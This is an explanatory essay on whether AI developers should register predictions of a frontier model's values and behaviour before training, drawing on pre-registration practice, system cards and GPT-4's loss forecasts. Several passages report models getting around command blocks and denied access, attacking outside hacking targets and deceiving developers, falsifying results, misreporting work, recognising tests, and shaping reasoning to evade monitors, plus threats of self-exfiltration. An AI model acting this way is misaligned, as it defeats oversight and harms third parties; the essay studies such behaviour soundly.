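# Registering Predictions of How a Frontier AI Model's Values and Behavior Will Generalize Before Training It

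## What it means to register a prediction about generalization

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on a limited set of examples, but people then use it in situations that none of the examples covered. Generalization refers to how the model applies what it learned in training to those new situations. Registering a prediction about generalization means fixing it in a dated record, along with the test for judging it, before anyone can know the result. A model's registration is the full set of these predictions. People disagree about whether AI developers should register predictions about the values and behavior of each frontier model before training it, and later publish how accurate the predictions were.

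### How developers make a frontier model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, often with images and audio as well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model can continue almost any document, though doing so well requires more than correct grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which two former colleagues want the same job. A good continuation depends on some representation of what each colleague wants and believes.

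Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce its own answers and reward the ones they prefer (reinforcement learning). Many developers write an alignment target, a description of the values and behavior they want the model to have. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution as examples. Developers typically train, test and train again until the results meet their specifications.

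### Why conduct outside the examples is an open question each time

Any set of examples is compatible with more than one lesson. Marks and colleagues give the example of a child who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying, but learns to be a good actor when praised for playing a bully in the school play. The child's actions may look much alike in both cases, but what the child learns depends on what the praise was for.

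Language models show a similar split. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it went on to express desires to harm humans or take over the world, though the training examples included nothing about either subject. This is called emergent misalignment, which means broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrowly bad examples. When researchers kept essentially the same code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad effect disappeared. Marks and colleagues explain both results by saying that training a model to give a certain answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. A programmer who slips in a security hole unasked is a different character from one who writes it on request. They are unsure how complete this explanation is, and they wrote it after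 the results were known.

Similar training also does not have the same effect on every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described why narrow data generalizes so broadly as contested. Good intentions in the training data do not guarantee good behavior either. Liu and colleagues point to evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer that changes its base model, post-training data or alignment target therefore cannot assume that the next model will behave like the last.

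### Targets, predictions and measurements

Suppose a developer wants its next model to admit mistakes. "The model should admit mistakes" is a target. It states what the developer wants, so no test result can prove it false. "After this training, the model will admit planted mistakes in 90 to 97% of long coding tasks" is a prediction. It specifies a training process, a situation, a countable behavior and a range, and it can turn out wrong. "The model admitted planted mistakes in 84% of 1,000 long coding tasks" is a measurement, available only after someone runs the test. (The figures are invented.) Developers already publish targets in documents such as Anthropic's constitution, and measurements in the system cards that accompany their models.

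These are easy to confuse because they agree when things go well, but they can differ. If the result is 84%, the prediction has failed, and the developer may well feel that the model falls short of the target too. Had the developer predicted 80 to 88%, the same result would have confirmed the prediction, but the model would be just as far from the target. A result of 99% would be better conduct than the developer forecast, but the prediction would still be wrong. A score for predictions therefore measures how well the developer understands its own training rather than how well the model behaves.

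A prediction also depends on how the result is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that measured rates of emergent misalignment in earlier work shift substantially when researchers re-score the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. A developer that chose the judge after the test could therefore move the result into or out of the predicted range without changing the model. A prediction must also specify whether it concerns the finished model's safety score or the change that training caused, because the score partly reflects how the model behaved before that training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), the forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will produce a statistically significant increase in a particular failure, compared with the same model before fine-tuning.

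### Registering a study and registering a forecast

The idea of a dated record comes from pre-registration in science. *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*, from the Center for Open Science, describes this as specifying a research plan before a study and submitting it to a registry. The purpose is to separate planned from unplanned work, because researchers cannot use the same data both to generate a hypothesis and to test it. The glossary of FORRT, an open-science teaching network, adds that the plan is time-stamped and that researchers typically file it with an independent party, so that others can see what changed afterwards.

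The Center for Open Science calls a preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and allows researchers to depart from it, but asks them to disclose the changes. It is stricter about reporting all the results. A researcher who plans 100 tests can expect about five to look significant by luck alone, and an article that discussed only those five would mislead its readers. A developer that registers 100 predictions and later publishes only the ones that came true would mislead readers in the same way.

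In ordinary pre-registration, a researcher states a hypothesis before a study, then gathers and analyzes the data and publishes, so readers get the prediction and the outcome together. Andrew Cesare Miller, a political scientist at the United States Naval Academy, has developed a template for a different practice, which Miller calls prediction registration. Scholars publish a forecast while the outcome is still unknown, and anyone can check it later. In an interview with the Center for Open Science, Miller says that predictions in leading international relations journals extended an average of eight years past publication, and that only about 1% of the articles with a prediction contained one that could be considered falsifiable. Scholars using the template state the theory behind the forecast, the variables, a measurable outcome, a time frame and the scope conditions (the circumstances in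 which the forecast applies).

A registration for a frontier model has something of both. The developer controls the training and runs most of the tests, as a researcher running a study would, but part of the outcome becomes known only when the public uses the model. Scope conditions matter a good deal here. The invented prediction above begins "after this training", so it no longer applies if the developer swaps out half the data midway. One remedy is the decision tree that the Center for Open Science recommends for conditional analyses, a set of if-then rules written in advance. A developer could register one range for the planned training and another for the planned training plus a further round of reinforcement learning.

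### Four moments at which to fix a prediction

The Center for Open Science grades preregistrations by what the researcher has already seen. The strictest grade requires that the data do not yet exist. The next grades, in decreasing strictness, cover data nobody has observed, data the researcher has not accessed, and data the researcher has accessed but not analyzed for the research question. Researchers can grade predictions about a model in the same way.

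| Moment | What the predictor can know | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | The planned data, computing power and alignment target; results from smaller and earlier models | Anything about the model itself |
| Before post-training | The base model and its behavior under test; the planned post-training data and methods | What post-training will do to this model |
| Before evaluation | The finished model, its training records and perhaps some early test results | The results of the tests that will judge the prediction |
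| Before release | The results of the developer's own evaluations | How the model behaves with real users |

The best-known prediction from **before pretraining** is about ability, not values. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to their losses, where C is the computing power and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. Extending the curve to GPT-4's computing power predicted its final loss accurately. OpenAI also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval. These were close for most of the problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.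 OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after the training run started and registered the programming forecasts before it finished. Both still amount to predictions from before pretraining, because the loss forecast used no partial results from the run and the programming forecasts used only information available before training.

Most work on predicting values and behavior makes its predictions before post-training, when there is a base model to examine. Liu and colleagues try to predict "alignment generalization", which is how training a model to follow one value changes its tendency to follow others it was not trained on. Their most successful methods use the base model's internal activity as it processes responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. If two values produce similar activity, the methods predict that training on one will strengthen the other. The forecaster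 in *Alignment Forecasting* has no access to the model whose behavior it predicts. Both studies are benchmarks that test whether information from before post-training is enough to predict fine-tuning results, which the researchers produced for the purpose. Neither is a developer's registered prediction about its own next model.

**Before evaluation**, the model exists and the predictor may have studied it closely, but has not seen the results to be predicted. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes "prediction evaluations" for this stage, which test how well someone can predict a model's results on evaluations they have not run. In Chan's main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator builds more tests with more varied inputs, describes them to the developer in a monitored setting where the developer cannot run them, and asks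 it to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the developer does not understand how its test results generalize. The regulator could make prediction harder by describing the tests only roughly, or by limiting the developer's time, computing power or access to the model.

Before releasing a model, a developer does not know how it will behave in actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an OpenAI method for forecasting this. The researchers take the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of each kind of misbehavior in those replies as the forecast, then measure the same rates in real traffic after release. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts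 before looking at the production figures, but the forecasts incorporated a change that OpenAI made to the method after the model was already public. Under the Center for Open Science's grading, this is a prediction about existing data that the researchers had not yet inspected, which is weaker than a forecast registered before release.

In practice, the moments at which a developer might register a prediction are hard to separate, especially during post-training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. A developer that makes a prediction after such an assessment knows more than it did before post-training but less than it will when the model is finished. It is sensible to classify a prediction by the evidence its maker had seen rather than by its date,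 and to require the registration to list that evidence.

By that rule, people outside a company can make an early prediction about a model that its developer has already trained. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) contains 11 forecasts, dated May 25, 2026, about models that its authors expected companies to release in the following months. One is that models trained on rewards for helpfulness will keep getting worse at holding back advice when someone needs sympathy. The authors give a threshold that would refute each forecast and promise to report every outcome. They acknowledge that they kept the list themselves rather than registering it with an independent registry, so readers have less assurance that it is complete and unaltered.

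### The three positions

People who make predictions earlier know less about the model, but the developer can still change more in response. Before pretraining, the developer can change everything, including the data, whereas just before release the main choices left are to delay the model, restrict it or train it further. Calls for prediction "before training" can mean before pretraining or before post-training. The second reading is more natural for values and behavior, since developers shape these mostly during post-training.

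Supporters of voluntary registration want developers to fix their predictions before training and publish the results, with no penalty for a wrong prediction except embarrassment. A stricter position makes good prediction a condition of training or release. Chan outlines, as an option for further study, a licensing regime in which a regulator could block either one until the developer predicts well enough. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes a third position, that nobody will soon be able to predict reliably whether an attempt to align a model will succeed, and that developers should focus on testing the model they have and retraining it when the tests find problems.

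## What developers publish about intended and observed behavior

What a registration would add depends on what developers already publish. The usual format is the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted each trained model to come with a short document under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance (such as demographic group), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Intended use comes closest to a statement about the future, but it covers what people should do with the model, and none of the headings is for what the developer expected to find.

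Companies still publish cards of this kind. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists about 50, nearly all with the date of publication or last update. For frontier models, developers also write much longer documents, usually called system cards, which cover both the model and the safeguards around it.

Developers have only recently added sections on alignment to these documents. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) described one 30-page alignment assessment as the first comprehensive one in the industry. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included a separate alignment assessment covering cheating, overreach and specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports measurements of safety-relevant behavior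 under two headings, malicious use and loss of control.

### Targets, and the predictions inside them

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how a model should behave by default and whose instructions it should follow when instructions conflict. Both documents describe intended behavior, but Anthropic also defends some of its choices with claims about how training generalizes, and those claims could turn out to be wrong.

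In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because training on rigid behavior might generalize badly. For example, Anthropic worries that if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person, it might learn more broadly that it is the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about helping people. The company has a similar worry about training a model for conformity and obedience.

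This is an implicit prediction, since it links a kind of training to a kind of generalization. A developer could make it explicit by training one copy of a base model on the rule and another on the reasons for recommending help, and stating beforehand how much more often the first copy would put self-protection ahead of the user in, say, legal or financial conversations. Anthropic's passage includes no such test or effect size, so it is hard to say what result would count against it. Anthropic also warns in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match the document, but this prediction is so safe that it could hardly fail.

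OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how to apply the principles in the Model Spec, the company's account of how its models should behave. OpenAI's aim was "judgment that generalizes to new situations", but the company does not say which new situations it expected this judgment to extend to or where it expected problems.

A developer's published record can be quite complete except for its predictions. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec has principles for how models should treat teenagers. OpenAI turned these into stricter rules for users under 18, built the rules into Astra's post-training, and then tested the model on difficult examples in six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six, but OpenAI did not publish what scores it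 expected the new training to produce.

### What the alignment sections measure

Several alignment tests in the Astra card begin just after something has blocked the model. In one, a second model that reviews risky commands has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, whereas Astra never did. In another test, the block comes from the working environment, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

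Another test uses very hard hacking exercises, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model was not supposed to attack. It designed the test after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models misbehaved severely while working on such problems. Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

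OpenAI also measures deception. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often. In simulated office software, where a careless model might leak data or make an unauthorized purchase, 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's had a misaligned outcome. Those figures fell to 8.0% and 3.0% when the models had the default instructions about when to ask for confirmation.

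OpenAI built the refused-command and denied-access tests after Astra had finished training, and revised the card six days after publication to make clear which tests these were. The company could not have trained Astra on tests that did not yet exist, so a good score is some evidence that a more general lesson carried over from training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker model that was not used to generate the training data. Building tests after training complicates registration, because a developer cannot name a test that has not been written. The developer could still predict behavior in a class of situations, such as when the model meets an obstacle during a task, and let someone else write the test later.

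Anthropic's assessments cover similar topics. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports on "constitutional adherence", which directly compares the model's behavior with the intended behavior. It also reports on the model's resistance to misuse and on risky behavior that the model initiates. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic counts deception and cooperation with a user's misuse among the misaligned behaviors.

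Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, became a prominent issue with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method for measuring it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts.

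| Model | Behavior measured | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Getting around restrictions, deceiving users, causing unintended harm at work, obeying messages from other agents | Mainly GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on most tests; more flags for searching for credentials; reasoning harder to monitor |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Adherence to the constitution, resistance to misuse, self-initiated risky behavior | Sonnet 4.6, and stronger Opus and Mythos models | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, with minor regressions; behind the stronger models |
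| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Misaligned actions such as deception, and cooperation with misuse | Opus 4.8 | Low, and about the same |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (cheema) | Evaluation awareness that shapes a choice | Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 | 43% of transcripts, up from 36%, 35% and 32% |

Every row compares a model with an earlier or sibling model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the Mythos 5.2 card, titles its section on alignment risk "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", where a delta is a change from what came before. Such comparisons help someone decide whether to switch models. They are less useful for judging whether a developer understands its training, because a model can improve on its predecessor for reasons the developer did not foresee.

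The tests also change between models. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. For Astra, it raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks in coding work from 6 to 11. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's system card, it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration, and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. The card lists these revisions in a dated change log, much as researchers who pre-register a study are expected to record departures from their plans. A prediction registered before training would have to specify which version of the test counts.

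### How the cards handle surprises

Developers do publish unwelcome results. The Astra card, for example, reports that the model can often follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI uses monitors to check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, so a model that can shape it at will is harder to supervise. OpenAI tested this ability with odd instructions, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

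Unlike in previous models, this ability rose especially during Astra's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is investigating why. It is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture did not cause the increase. The investigation suggests that OpenAI did not expect the increase, but the company gives no earlier estimate to compare with the 60.9%.

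Sometimes a card describes a result as expected. Older models refused fewer of the jailbreak prompts than Astra did, and OpenAI calls this expected because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. The explanation is probably correct, but OpenAI gives it alongside the result, so it carries less weight than if OpenAI had stated it before the test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a more serious discrepancy when it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly,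 Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

In OpenAI's own test with the planted flag, by contrast, Astra made no attacks. Both tests put a model stuck on a hard hacking task within reach of an illegitimate shortcut, yet extrapolating from one to the other would have been badly wrong. OpenAI did caution that the absence of attacks on two planted services during unusual exercises is weak evidence about other tasks. Predicting the institute's result would have been a much harder test of OpenAI's understanding, and is close to what Chan's prediction evaluations would require. However, Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, which complicates the comparison because the institute does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's behavior.

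Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at maximum reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

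Surprises can also change a company's overall judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for revising what amounts to a forecast, but "very low" and "low" are not probabilities, so nobody can work out how far off the first assessment was.

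Anthropic made a plainer prediction when it released Claude Fable 5. It had tested Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, and therefore wrote that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar". It is plausible that test results carry over from one product to the other, but Anthropic made this prediction after training and does not say how large a difference would refute it.

### Forecasts inside safety frameworks

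Forecasts play a larger part in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how companies will manage severe risks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, describes how members specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Members then test whether a model has those capabilities.

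The Frontier Model Forum lists planned increases in model size among the considerations that affect when to run an assessment, along with the type of risk and how easily a company could reverse a deployment. A developer that schedules extra tests because its next model will be much larger is acting on a forecast. The forum also discusses leading indicators that might give early warning of a capability, and ways to identify which training runs need more extensive evaluation. It notes that benchmark results may not be informative before fine-tuning, which limits early testing. Its guidance concerns capabilities and expressly leaves out how to determine a model's alignment.

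Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to identifying capability levels that could pose severe risks, and to checking for them throughout a model's life cycle. The April 2026 version added a lower set of thresholds called "Tracked Capability Levels", according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary. Reaching one triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the model reaches the more serious critical level. Under this system, Google does not need to predict exactly when a model will become dangerous, as long as the model reliably reaches the lower level first.

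A forecast about Astra changed how OpenAI handled the model during development. OpenAI concluded that Astra "might reach" the Critical level of cyber capability in its own framework, the highest concern it had yet faced in that area. It encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them, and monitored all tool use by Astra models, alerting people who could stop the work. It also required the models to pass alignment evaluations before wider internal use, and paused work that did not yet comply. Astra did reach the Critical level.

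So a forecast can be useful even if no one scores it. Predicting that a model might cross a threshold was enough to justify precautions whose burden was small compared with the harm they guarded against. But one success doesn't show whether OpenAI is good at such forecasts. Judging that would require a list of the occasions on which the company thought a model might cross a threshold, including those when nothing happened, with the probability it assigned each time.

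Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates progress in AI, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Ten weeks earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's internal research was in line with current trends.

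Anthropic's announcement is strong evidence that a frontier developer can act on a prediction about models it has not yet built. It would be odd for the same company to maintain that predictions are too speculative to write down. However, the announcement is about how fast AI will advance, which a company can extrapolate from a series of past models. Predicting whether the next Claude will behave consistently when it thinks nobody is watching is a different task, and may well be much harder.

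A passage in the Astra card comes closer to tying a company's decisions to values. OpenAI says that it will not accept a further decline in its ability to monitor models beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate that their alignment generalizes. It does not give the limit there or say what it expects the next model to do.

### The missing prediction

In the denied-access test, OpenAI wanted Astra to respect the warning every time, but Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs. In the alignment section, the company does not say what rate it expected the new training to produce on this or any other test, and it does not date any expectation to before training. The section's one explicit forecast, of misbehavior in internal coding work, comes from simulating the deployment of a model that OpenAI had already trained.

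That is good evidence about OpenAI's practice with this model, but much weaker evidence about other developers' practice. OpenAI's researchers did expect Astra's training data to improve the model's conduct, which is why they chose it, and they presumably had some idea of how much. The company has also registered predictions before, as it did with its GPT-4 forecasts. For Astra's values and behavior, the card gives a target and a measurement, but readers can't tell which of the improvements OpenAI foresaw.

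## The case for registering predictions before training

Supporters of voluntary registration want a developer to publish what it expected from a model, alongside what it wanted and what it measured. They argue that if the developer records its expectations early enough, outsiders can judge whether it understands what its training does, which they cannot judge from a good test score alone.

### From tests to untested situations

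Chan, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, gives the fullest version of the underlying argument. It starts from the fact that evaluations cover few of the situations a model will encounter. Users soon try prompts that no evaluator thought of, and some found ways around GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release. Users also discover capabilities that nobody expected. After GPT-3 came out, people found that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step made it significantly better at many tasks.

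A developer can run more tests, but Chan thinks real conditions vary too much to test them all. Anyone who calls a model safe is therefore relying on beliefs about which conditions it will meet and how its behavior there will differ from its behavior in the tests. Chan's proposal deals with the differences in behavior.

Chan's prediction evaluations, in which a developer forecasts results it has not seen, test that belief directly. If the developer cannot predict how the model will do on a few more tests, it probably cannot predict what the model will do in the world, where conditions vary much more. If it predicts well, that is evidence that it can use its tests to make sensible decisions. The argument seems stronger when predictions fail than when they succeed, because a developer that predicts results on similar tests well may still be wrong about very different situations.

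Chan is considering a model that already exists, and is unsure whether the exercise would be worthwhile. Supporters of registration apply the same reasoning before training. This removes one practical difficulty, since a developer cannot secretly run the tests on a model it has not trained. Accurate predictions would also show that the developer understands how training shapes behavior, because at that stage it has only its plans and its experience with other models to go on. It needs that understanding when it decides how to train the model, and a failed test of the finished model comes too late to inform that decision.

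### Hindsight and the value of a correct prediction

After seeing a surprising result, people easily find reasons they should have expected it. For example, someone who learns that empathy training can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories might say that the model learned to go along with whatever people believe. If the result had been the opposite, they could just as easily have said that a model that cares about people would avoid misleading them. A dated prediction stops a developer from choosing between these explanations after seeing the result. This matters even for honest developers, because people tend to misremember how confident they were.

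How much a correct prediction should impress an outsider depends on how easily someone without any understanding could have made it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this precise. Let U mean "the developer understands how its training generalizes", and let a hit be a prediction that comes true. Then:

P(U | hit) = P(hit | U) × P(U) / [P(hit | U) × P(U) + P(hit | not U) × P(not U)]

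Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer understands its model. The developer makes a prediction that is 90% likely to come true if it has this understanding and 60% likely if it does not. If the prediction comes true, the outsider's estimate rises only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. If the prediction were still 90% likely to come true with understanding but only 10% likely without it, the estimate would rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

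Developers learn little from a prediction unless it is risky, meaning that a developer who didn't understand how models generalize would probably get it wrong. A forecast that the next model will do better than the last on most safety tests is not very risky, since developers try to improve their models and often succeed. It would have been much riskier to forecast, before training GPT-6 Astra, that it would look for a way around denied access in 15 to 25% of runs, when its predecessor did so in 64%.

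A prediction can also be hard to get right without being informative. If a hit would be 15% likely with understanding and 10% likely without it, the belief rises to the same 39% as in the first example, because the increase depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Many safe predictions can together provide strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Six independent hits, each 90% likely with understanding and 60% likely without it, would raise the belief to about 83%, slightly more than one risky hit. In practice, predictions about a single model tend to succeed or fail together, so a long list of safe hits is weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

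The weak point in this calculation is the chance that a developer who doesn't understand the model would still predict correctly. The developer would like everyone to think this chance is low. Chan suggests estimating it by asking an independent control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, to predict the same results. If the group does as well as the developer, the developer's inside knowledge hasn't improved its predictions.

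### Choosing between theories of alignment

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to compare theories about how training works. Some alignment researchers think that a model's values come mostly from its training data, and that the model will generalize roughly as an ordinary person would guess after watching it in training. Others expect current methods to work well on chatbots but fail once models are highly agentic and well aware of their situation. People on each side can usually explain a result afterwards. If they assigned probabilities beforehand, and one side put 60% on the range where the result fell while the other put 20%, the odds should shift by a factor of three toward the first side's theory.

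Registered predictions can help decide between theories only where the theories predict different things that researchers can observe. Researchers who expect good behavior to break down late often say they expect fairly good behavior until then, so they and more optimistic researchers might register nearly the same predictions for the next model and get nearly the same score. That would not show the pessimists are wrong. Registration would still be useful if it pushed both sides to look for a disagreement they could test sooner, such as how a model's behavior will change as it gets better at recognizing tests.

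### Harm before release

Another argument for early prediction is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that harm. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, describes three such risks. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals while working inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR adds that a model could misbehave even during training.

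Training is also harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, but thieves can still take it as long as the company keeps a copy. METR therefore wants developers to forecast the capabilities of future models and avoid building any that their safeguards cannot handle. It still thinks testing before release is probably necessary.

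METR asks for forecasts of a model's capabilities but not its values. The danger from a model with unintended goals depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do, so a capability forecast would cover only part of it. A developer that expects its next model to be able to sabotage research has good reason to ask how likely the model is to try.

Advance warning could also help people outside the developer. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that schools, universities and retraining services could prepare more easily if they knew in advance what a model was likely to be able to do. It also suggests a way to check developers' claims about expected capability. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, imply that computing power, the amount of data and expected capability should be roughly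 in proportion. A regulator could therefore notice if a developer planned an enormous training run but claimed to expect a model with modest capabilities. Regulators could not check predictions about honesty in a similar way, because there is no known method for working out how honest a model should be from the size of its training run.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The best precedent from a frontier developer is OpenAI's work on GPT-4. Extensive tuning was not feasible on a model that large, so OpenAI needed training methods that behaved predictably from small models to big ones, and it checked them by forecasting GPT-4's performance from small models. OpenAI also argued that knowing a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment.

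The loss forecast used the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is computing power. Because b is negative, the loss falls and levels off toward c as computing power grows. OpenAI extended the curve across a ten-thousandfold gap in computing power to predict GPT-4's loss on a large body of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows the result in a graph, but does not state the size of the error.

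Few people outside the field care about a model's loss, so OpenAI also made its HumanEval forecasts, which concern how well a model writes short functions in the programming language Python. For a set of problems P, it found that this relationship approximately held:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C⁻ᵏ

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The left side is the average negative logarithm of the pass rate across the set of problems, so it is zero for a model that always succeeds and rises as success becomes rarer. Because α and k are positive, it falls as computing power grows. If k were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, a thousandfold increase in computing power would roughly halve the left side, which would take a typical pass rate from 25% to 50%. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

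Very low pass rates are hard to estimate because a model might need a huge number of attempts to succeed even once. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets based on how smaller models had done on them. Its graph shows the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other buckets were almost as good, except for the miss on the easiest one. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this miss, which it could easily have left out.

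OpenAI says that it made the loss forecast after training had started, but that neither forecast used any results from the run. If so, the predictions are as informative as ones made the day before the run. But outsiders have to trust the company on this, and they learned of the predictions from the same report that gave the results. A public record of the predictions from before the run would have removed the doubt with almost no effort.

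OpenAI also gives an example of how extrapolation can fail. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted that it would do badly. OpenAI cites this as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

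OpenAI said it planned to refine its methods and "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It does not appear to have published another such registration since. Williams and colleagues made forecasts about GPT-5.4's misbehavior, but they did so after OpenAI had trained the model.

### Registered forecasts since GPT-4

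The practice has been adopted elsewhere, including by Marin, an open project to train language models that publishes its code, data and training logs as it works. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin pre-registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The forecast relied on smaller models, used 300 times less computing power than the run itself, and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

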